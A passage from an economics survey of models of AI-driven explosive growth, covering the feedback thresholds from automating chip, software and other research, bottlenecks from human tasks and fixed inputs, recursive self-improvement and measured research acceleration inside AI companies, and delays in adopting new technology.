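The subscripts stand for production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A). Each f is the fraction of people's current tasks that AI takes over. Work that ordinary machines already do is counted in α, not in f.

The left side measures how much further AI labour eventually rises as a result of an initial one percent increase.

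| Term | Effect of one percent more AI labour | Size if AI does all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | More output, which buys more chips | 1 |
| r_S f_S | Better software, so each chip does more work | about 1 |
| r_H f_H | Better chips, so the same money buys more computing | 5 |
| r_A f_A/(1−α) | Better technology elsewhere, which raises output and buys more chips | 0.53 |

The division by 1−α accounts for the accumulation of ordinary capital, as in Zeira's model. With α = 0.4, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or 1.67 percent. Capital accumulation also explains why f_Y has no coefficient. AI labour directly adds (1−α) × f_Y percent to output, and capital accumulation eventually raises that gain to f_Y percent.

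The values r_H = 5 and r_A = 0.32 come from Bloom and colleagues. For software, the slides use a value of one, rounded from Erdil and colleagues' estimates of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. These numbers reproduce the paper's thresholds.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of the coefficients | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5 | 13% |
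| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | about 1 | about 100% |
| Production only | 1 | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.53 | not possible |

The last row agrees with Trammell and Korinek's result for automating research alone. Their model uses economy-wide returns to research and has no separate chip sector.

Most of the difference between this paper and earlier ones comes from chips. If software and chip quality never improved, the condition would be f_Y + 0.53 f_A > 1, and AI would have to take over 65 percent of people's tasks. Together with what ordinary capital already does, machines would then account for 79 percent of production, compared with 76 percent under the condition from Aghion and colleagues. Adding software research at its estimated returns lowers the required share of people's tasks from 65 percent to 39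 percent, and adding hardware research lowers it to 13 percent.

The low threshold therefore depends on chip research keeping the high returns it had during the decades of Moore's law. If those returns dropped to one, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 28 percent. The estimated returns to software research matter much less here, since using 0.825 or 1.3 moves the threshold by less than one percentage point. But if only software research is automated, AI would need to do 77 percent of the tasks with returns of 1.3, and even full automation would not be enough with returns of 0.825.

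In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in goods production. The condition gives a ratio of five for that comparison. Ten is roughly the ratio between hardware research and research outside computing.

Growth also rises well before the threshold. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks everywhere, the equations imply that long-run output growth is multiplied by

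(1−f)/(1−7.5f)

At 5 percent automation, growth is 1.5 times as fast as without AI. At 10 percent it is 3.6 times as fast, and at 12 percent almost nine times. By this formula, growth doubles at about 7 percent automation, while the column gives 8 percent. A small error in measuring f would hardly matter at 3 percent, but at 12 percent it could change the result from fast growth to explosive growth.

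### A singularity in six years

In the paper's best-known simulation, AI suddenly takes over all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. With software returns of one, the left side of the condition is 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or 1.33. Software research alone reaches the threshold of 1, and hardware research accounts for three-quarters of the remaining 0.33.

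A sum only moderately above one leads to such an early date because AI is already growing very fast. According to the column, the computing power needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

A simplified version with a single technology shows how much the starting point matters. If that technology does all its own research, with returns r and initial growth rate g₀, the date of the explosion is

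t* = 1/(λ × (1−1/r) × g₀)

Letting r stand for the sum in the explosion condition and setting λ at 0.5 gives these dates.

| Sum of the feedback terms | Technology initially triples every year | Technology initially grows 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 38 years | 2,100 years |
| 1.15 | 14 years | 770 years |
| 1.33 | 7 years | 400 years |
| 1.63 | 5 years | 260 years |

The second and fourth rows correspond to the simulation with software returns of 0.825 and 1.3. An error as large as the gap between those values, in this one parameter, changes the time to explosion by a factor of three. According to the column, an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode.

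The six years also start when AI takes over the tasks, not today. If automation came gradually, growth would accelerate later. The starting growth rate could also be lower by then, because much of the recent increase in computing power came from AI companies spending far more on chips, and they cannot raise spending at that rate forever. In the model, chip purchases are a fixed fraction of output, so once spending stops outpacing the economy, the number of chips can grow quickly only if output grows quickly or chips get better.

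Returns to software research are the most uncertain input, since estimates from a chess engine and from computer vision may not apply to large AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) compares published estimates, which range from 0.83 for chess to 1.89 for language models. At 1.89, software research could explode without help from any other sector once AI did 53 percent of it. But the uncertainty range for the language-model estimate is 1.07 to 3.21, and its low end is only slightly above one.

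### Can anything reach infinity?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that recent models make a true singularity look easier than it is. The models assume that growth depends on a power of the technology level, as in Ȧ = A^r. Under this assumption, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Other forms allow growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date. If Ȧ = A × log A, for example, a technology level that starts at 2 reaches about one million after three units of time and has 45 digits after five.

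Ord traces the difference to the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Suppose each generation of AI is ten times as efficient as the one before. If every generation takes a month, efficiency rises a trillionfold in a year but never becomes infinite. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. A singularity therefore requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero.

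This is a serious problem for the six-year date, because most of the feedback above the threshold comes from hardware. Software developers can put a better algorithm to use within days, but a better chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. The explosion condition contains no such delays. We can still use it to determine whether each round of feedback is larger than the last, but the dates come out too early if some rounds take years.

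Ord still considers such models useful over a limited range, so the simulation is best read as a forecast that growth will speed up dramatically within several years, until a limit outside the model constrains it.

Ord also notes that these models treat AI progress as growth in the quantity of AI labour, so a more intelligent AI counts only as more workers of the same kind. The models may therefore understate how fast research could accelerate.

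### How fast automation must move when tasks are complements

All the thresholds so far assume σ = 1. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI, so they also examine σ < 1.

Let Z be the amount of AI labour in a sector and L the amount of human labour. AI does a fraction f of the tasks. The effect of AI on the sector can be summarized by s, the percentage rise in the sector's effective labour from one percent more AI labour. In a competitive market, s is also AI's share of spending on labour of both kinds. It follows from the formula for the split of income in the model by Aghion and colleagues, with AI labour in place of capital:

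(1−s)/s = ((1−f)/f)^(1/σ) × (Z/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

When σ is one, the last factor equals one, so s equals f however much AI labour there is. When σ is below one, s falls as Z/L rises, which is the cost disease within each sector. The column calls this "endogenous dampening".

In the explosion condition, s then takes the place of f, and a sum that starts above one can fall below it. To prevent this, AI has to take over more tasks. For s to hold steady, the two factors on the right must cancel out:

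rate of fall of (1−f)/f = (1−σ) × growth of Z/L

At σ = 0.5, if AI labour grows 60 percent a year relative to human labour, the ratio of human tasks to AI tasks must fall 30 percent a year to keep AI's influence constant, with both rates compounded continuously. Starting from an even split, AI would have to do 82 percent of the tasks after five years and 95 percent after ten. AI's influence would grow if the ratio fell faster and shrink if it fell more slowly.

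The table shows what happens at σ = 0.5 if AI does half the tasks at the start and its influence is also 50 percent.

| AI labour relative to human labour | AI's influence if it still does half the tasks | Share of tasks needed to keep its influence at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 76% |
| 100 | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 97% |

Recent growth in AI labour has exceeded 60 percent. If software efficiency triples in a year and computing power more than triples, AI labour grows about tenfold. With a constant human workforce, the rows of the table are then one year apart, and AI would need to take over about two-thirds of the remaining human tasks every year.

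The requirement gets stricter during an explosion. AI labour then grows at an accelerating rate, so no constant pace of automation is enough. Progress in AI would have to drive automation directly, with each large gain in AI labour allowing more tasks to be automated.

This explains much of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti, in whose slow-growth simulation automation continues at its past pace. That pace automates 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. With σ at 0.3 and machines doing 81 percent of tasks, it would keep AI's influence steady only if AI labour grew at most about 3 percent a year faster than human labour. Both papers can be right about the mechanism while differing on whether AI will automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

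### Software could explode without the economy

Lower values of σ weaken the feedback between sectors in the six-year simulation, an effect that its headline result does not show. AI does all the software research in the simulation, so no human task can slow that sector. In the other sectors AI does only 5 percent of the work, and with lower σ its influence fades towards zero as AI labour becomes plentiful. The sum in the explosion condition then falls from 1.33 towards the software returns alone. Software keeps accelerating only if those returns are above one, and nobody has measured them well enough to know whether they are.

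Even if software did explode, output would barely rise. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour in 5 percent of production tasks raises effective labour in production by about 11 percent, assuming the displaced workers move smoothly to the other 95 percent. The 2025 slides state that any explosion in AI technology causes an explosion of the same form in output. This is true of the equation they use, in which output is proportional to a power of technology, but not when production includes tasks in which AI cannot replace people.

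A task that AI can never do eventually ends the explosion in its sector. Suppose people must always do 1 percent of the tasks. The ratio (1−f)/f then cannot fall below about 0.01, while AI labour keeps growing, so AI's influence shrinks towards zero. With unlimited AI labour, the sector's effective labour approaches the same ceiling as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, L/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ)). At f = 99 percent, this is 10,000 times what the same people could do alone if σ = 0.5, and about 700 times if σ = 0.3. A research sector could therefore transform a technology before it reached the ceiling. Once it did, progress would again depend on the number of human researchers.

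The sectors can reach their ceilings separately, so a child care task that always requires a human does not slow an AI that is rewriting its own code. However, the paper's production sector combines child care with chip factories. If AI could run the factories but not provide child care, the feedback loop from output to chips would be stronger than in the model.

### Land and other fixed factors

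Land differs from labour because neither people nor AI can produce more of it. With σ = 1, including land makes little difference to the thresholds. If land earns 5 percent of income, capital 40 percent and labour 55 percent, AI's contribution through production falls from f_Y to 0.55/0.6 × f_Y, or 0.92 f_Y, and the threshold for automation everywhere stays at about 13 percent.

The effect is larger when AI does all production but no research. Machines that build more machines would put the economy exactly at the threshold if production didn't need land. Because it does, each round of expansion is 8 percent smaller than the last, and accumulating machines cannot cause an explosion on its own. Automating about 8 percent of software research, or less than 2 percent of hardware research, would be enough to return the economy to the threshold.

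If land is a complement to everything else, it acts like a task that nobody can automate. At σ = 0.5, unlimited amounts of every other input would raise output at most 20-fold, equivalent to about 150 years of growth at 2 percent a year. Technology that gets more out of each acre, such as taller buildings or better crops, would raise that limit. The same reasoning applies to any other input in fixed supply that has no substitute.

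### How to measure the speed of automation

Because s in the formula for AI's influence is a share of spending, it can be measured by comparing what a sector spends on AI labour with what it pays people, without a list of tasks or an estimate of σ. If AI labour gets much cheaper and its share of spending holds steady or rises, automation is keeping pace. If the share falls, people are becoming the bottleneck.

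Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of US business income fell over the past quarter century while chips improved enormously, so ordinary computers would have failed this test. Language models may be different because they can do many more kinds of work.

Applying the test to AI research requires better accounts than companies now publish. A company's computing bill mixes the cost of running AI researchers, the only part that counts as AI labour here, with the cost of training models and running experiments. A company might also spend heavily because it expects AI to be useful later, which would raise the share before automation had happened.

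Tadepalli instead infers the human share of AI research from the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR measures length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. This length doubled every 131 days between 2023 and the beginning of 2026. If AI can do every task up to that length and none beyond it, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work in METR's set of 96 tasks. The human share would then shrink by 69 percent a year, counting only progress from better software. Tadepalli calculates that a fall of about 28 percent would be enough at σ = 0.61, so on this evidence AI companies are automating research quickly enough.

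That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR selected tasks with measurable results, but a company's hardest work may be deciding what to attempt. The calculation also assumes that the amount of very long work keeps shrinking at the same rate as tasks get longer, which rules out the possibility that some research will always need people.

Direct counts of tasks would avoid those assumptions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work.

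It takes two figures to show the speed. If AI's share of tasks rose from 26 to 40 percent in a year, the ratio of human to AI tasks would fall from 2.8 to 1.5. At σ = 0.5, AI's influence would then hold steady only if AI labour grew less than 3.6-fold relative to human labour, well below the tenfold growth implied by recent trends.

Weighting tasks by the time staff spend on them could distort such a comparison. When AI takes over a task, staff spend more time on the others, which then count for more in the next survey, so the automated share appears to rise more slowly than it does. A fixed list of tasks would solve this. The research group Epoch AI has published a first version with over sixty tasks in AI research, partly so that others can track the fraction AI has automated.

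Outsiders also need access to the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had wide access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to AP (2026), the published result is that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. That result does not measure how much of the work has moved from people to AI.

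All these measurements cover research inside AI companies. No comparable survey covers the companies that design and manufacture chips, even though a task in chip research counts five times as much in the explosion condition as one in software research.

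## Models of AI companies: can AI research speed itself up?

An AI company can use its own models to look for better algorithms, which then produce better models. Davidson and colleagues treat this loop as one part of an economy-wide system. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine it on its own in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is probably not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

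Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that helps improve itself, while others use it only for fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues instead define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the company adds no staff or computing power.

### Three links in a loop

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If new methods reach the same ability with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. Suppose one percent better algorithms raise a model's capability by v percent, and one percent more capability raises research effort by u percent. One percent better algorithms then raise research effort by u × v percent. In the idea production function Ȧ = R^λ A^φ, the growth rate of A keeps rising if

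φ + λ × u × v > 1

If φ is below one, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1−φ gives

r × u × v > 1

where r is again the returns to research. The product is the size of each round of improvement relative to the one before.

A machine able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find too quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" cause one.

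### Reproducing the calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

The estimate of r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so r is about one. The value of v is estimated from the relationship between computing power and index scores, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. This gives v = 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index score.

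The loop sustains itself if those 7 points in turn triple research effort. That requires u to be at least 1/6.5, so each point must raise research effort by at least about 15 percent (nearly 17 percent with exact compounding).

To estimate the recent gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. The two models are 16 points apart. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at the start of that period were not clearly above zero, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). Passing the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over the whole period.

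On these numbers, r × u × v is 0.56. The table shows how the product changes if one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|
| Main calibration | 0.56 |
| Fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research costs | 0.19 |
| r = 1.89, the highest estimate for language models | 1.06 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
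| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 1.13 |

The tenfold figure is one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. Any one of three plausible changes to the calibration pushes the loop past the threshold, so it may already be self-sustaining. The average over 16 points also would not show a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising.

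### The weakest inputs

Of the three inputs, u, the response of research effort to capability, is the least well supported. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on it, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. None of these figures measures research effort as a whole. METR (2026) objected to the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report because of the survey's sample size, its framing and how hard it is for people to judge such effects.

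Another way to estimate u is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of the extent to which better models can replace additional copies. Old estimates put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold. No company publishes its share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

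That growth also implies a lower r if AI labour is already a large part of research effort, because total effort would then have grown faster than the threefold rate in the calibration. The estimate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, because few companies have disclosed how much computing power they used to train models since 2024.

### What could weaken the loop

The weak-link argument applies within a single company. Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall if some input does not keep up. For example, human labour becomes the limit if AI can write and run experiments but lacks the judgment to choose good ones.

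Computing power has three separate uses, and it could become scarce for any of them. One use is experimental computing, which tests ideas. A shortage of it slows AI research in the same way that scarce laboratory tests slow research in the search models. Another is inference computing, which runs the AI researchers, so a fixed supply of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

More copies may not help much anyway. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. For people, each 1 percent of extra speed took about $2,500 of labour. Agents found the first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are better evidence of this pattern than of the dollar amount.

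Training computing is the computing used to produce the final model. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, so better methods can fail to improve models when the supply of chips is fixed. As an extreme case, the paper sets capability equal to T × the smaller of A and T, where T is training computing and A is the quality of algorithms. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further does nothing. One study found that innovations between 2012 and 2023 made training nearly 7,000 times as efficient at the largest scale, but Tadepalli calculates that only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. However, researchers may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips, and they might look for different methods if the supply were fixed.

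The last possible limit is data. Some researchers think most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Filtering web text may give only a one-time gain, but AI could help produce new practice problems for later models. More users and revenue can also bring in data and chips, though that feedback is slower and depends on investors and customers.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

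A company short of computing power might still progress faster if better researchers chose their experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution σ between research staff and computing power to measure how far this is possible. They also derived what an intelligence explosion would require if the supply of chips were fixed and AI could fully replace human researchers.

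| σ between staff and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | r > 1 |
| One | r × labour's share of research costs > 1 |
| Below one | φ > 1 |

If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a constant human staff could also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

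Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of the computing used in training. They inferred σ from how strongly companies shifted towards computing when wages rose relative to the price of computing.

The first version uses total research computing and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing are strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its newest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

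The two answers conflict because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing halves but the newest model needs four times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs twice as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they did so because computing was cheap, they were substituting it for staff, but if they did so even though experiments were becoming more expensive, they could not do without the experiments.

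Each version has a serious weakness. Controlling for model size reversed the result of the total-computing version, which should not happen if total computing is the right measure. The experiments version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio never changed, but holding it constant also holds constant the number of full-scale experiments, whose effect they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs in 2024, which is 27 times the assumed ratio.

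### The case for experiments

More years of company data may not resolve the conflict, because wages, chip prices and model sizes have all changed together. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for experiments instead in a 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their own estimates from historical data leave r very uncertain. They produced the 1.89 figure for language models, but their estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

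An experiment could change one input and hold the others fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest running the experiment with AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

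The managers' answers would probably provide little information about σ. The table shows how much progress speeds up when only the number of researchers rises, assuming staff and computing each take half of spending and λ = 1.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

A manager would have to distinguish a 33 percent gain from a 46 percent gain. A tenfold change makes the cases easy to distinguish, and AI agents make a change of that size affordable.

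### Faster at AI research but not at other work

An acceleration inside AI companies might not reach the rest of the economy. AI research can speed itself up using only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, but economic output depends on broad abilities. Better algorithms may improve those less and less, for example because nobody has enough data on the relevant work.

Suppose the loop lets each 1 percent improvement in algorithms raise their growth rate by 0.2 percent, but the same improvement weakens their effect on broad abilities by 0.3 percent. The growth rate of broad abilities then falls by about 0.1 percent with each such improvement. AI research accelerates, while AI's usefulness elsewhere improves more and more slowly.

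Recent measurements fit this pattern so far. Epoch AI found that progress was accelerating on three metrics, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A separate test that gave models no external tools showed no acceleration, although a year of earlier data is too little to be sure. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

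Weak judgment could also slow the feedback loop, since AI research includes designing evaluations, which takes judgment. But progress on narrow tasks may also improve AI at broader ones. For example, an AI that only optimizes benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn new kinds of work from few examples.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement in the same step only reduces the total to 50.5, a further gain of 9 percent. Further progress then depends on the step that AI has not improved.

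Some steps also have a natural ceiling. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that stops when the easy component no longer limits progress. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, as in making models run faster, and least with new model designs, which take many to test. A company in a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion, because r × u × v may exceed one for a while.

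### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency, two kinds of progress that a single capability index combines. Capability is the share f of research tasks that are automated. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, so doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency. With a fixed number of people and chips, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

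Let L be the number of human researchers and X the number of researchers that the company's AI is worth. Research capacity cannot exceed either of two limits:

L + X and L/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

The second is the ceiling that human tasks impose in the earlier models, here with σ at 0.61. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI equivalent to 10,000 more. If the AI can do only half of the tasks, research capacity stays below that of about 590 researchers, because the other half still depends on the 100 people. Capacity stays below 200 if the AI can do 99 percent of the tasks but is equivalent to only 100 researchers, because the same supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

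For growth to explode, each limit must rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, both of which must exceed one:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate of fall of the human share of tasks / [(1−σ) × growth of research effort]

The capability returns are 3.45, based on the trend in task length and a research staff that more than doubles each year. The efficiency returns are only 1.07, a figure that combines four very different estimates.

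| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied returns | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run models at a fixed score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1/2 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 1/6 |
| Computing needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 | 1/6 |

Dropping the last row would raise the combined figure to 1.26. Counting experimental computing as part of research effort would lower it to 0.80.

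In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, the returns to efficiency and capability both exceeded one 49 percent of the time. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent of cases, only capability in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of cases is sounder. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

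Tadepalli suggests that a government could slow AI by limiting efficiency progress, and calculates that reducing the efficiency returns by 6 percent would be enough at the central estimate. However, the plausible range for those returns, 0.45 to 2.52, is too wide for a regulator to rely on that number. The model also leaves out experimental computing, the possible bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, and it cannot describe fully automated research because it assumes that people always do some tasks.

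### Agents at OpenAI and longer tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports on the use of agents in the company's own research. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

If success rates measured the automated share, the ratio of human to AI work would have fallen almost threefold in seven months. At σ = 0.5, people would then become a tighter bottleneck only if AI labour grew more than eightfold in that time. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they still have to check the results. The success rates also don't cover tasks that take weeks. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models, and such unevenness could produce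 growth spurts.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete is now doubling about every 3.6 months. Using that rate in Tadepalli's formula raises the capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1 but doesn't change the efficiency returns, which are more doubtful.

### Is Anthropic's research already accelerating?

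The most thorough outside assessment is METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

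METR's staff guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that research sped up when only labour had accelerated, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views. The CES function supports this argument. Suppose labour accounts for 55 percent of research costs and λ = 1. If computing stays on its old trend, a 1.9-fold acceleration needs 3.2 times as much labour at σ = 1 and 7.2 times as much at σ = 0.5. If σ is close to zero, no amount of labour is enough. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would fit a σ near one. Davidson adds that computing could still become a bottleneck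 later.

The argument fails if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments when its researchers become more productive. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If computing grew in step with AI-assisted labour, labour would account for only 55 percent of their combined effect, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to 44 percent. METR's finding about training computing does not address this objection, because computing for experiments is a separate input. The growth of Anthropic's experimental computing would show which account is right, but outsiders do not have a complete record.

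Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

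Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubling of speed does not show that the acceleration will compound, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without further additions. With r × u × v at 0.56, a better model would still speed up research for a time, but each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Davidson thinks the evidence could still go either way, and expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration does not compound.

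## From invention to use: models of adoption and investment

Faster research changes the economy only once hospitals, factories and offices use the results. The basic growth equations omit this stage, and economists who model it do so in one of four ways.

| Deployment as | Example | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A delay | Drug trials | Postpones it |
| Complementary investment | Retraining staff | Lowers measured productivity at first and raises it later |
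| A rising cost of fast expansion | Building chip factories | Slows it, and slows fast growth most |
| An input in fixed supply | Land | Can cap output, depending on how well other inputs replace it |

### A delay: drug trials

Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test in patients. If AI made discovery instant, patients would get the drug after eight years instead of ten. Halving the length of the trials, with discovery still taking two years, would get it to them after six. If people discount future benefits at 5 percent a year, instant discovery makes the drug worth 10 percent more today, and the shorter trials make it worth 22 percent more.

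The gain for the whole industry can be larger, but it comes later. If AI doubled the number of equally good candidates and hospitals could run twice as many trials, approvals would stay the same for eight years and then double. If hospitals could not run that many, the extra candidates would wait in a queue, and AI would help only by choosing better ones, as in the search models.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with generative AI. Phase 3 is usually the last round of testing before a developer applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Better discovery software cannot shorten that wait. AI could shorten future trials by helping to choose patients or by predicting results from early signs, but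 regulators would have to accept the evidence.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the investment that firms have to make before they benefit from a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, such as electricity or computing. This investment includes redesigning procedures, retraining staff and writing software. Accountants treat much of it as a running cost, so official statistics don't count what it creates as an asset.

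An earlier draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the example of a company that starts selling online. The company normally produces $100 million of goods a year. For two years, a tenth of its resources go into building the ordering system and teaching customers to use it. Output falls to $90 million, and measured productivity drops by 10 percent, even though the company also creates a $10 million asset each year. Then everyone returns to their old work, and the new system raises output to $103 million. Measured productivity is now 3 percent above its starting point, but the extra $3 million is a return on $20 million of unrecorded capital, so true productivity never changed. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its old level, roughly like a J.

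The draft derives the error for a whole economy:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (multiplier − 1) × investment share × (growth of investment − growth of capital stock)

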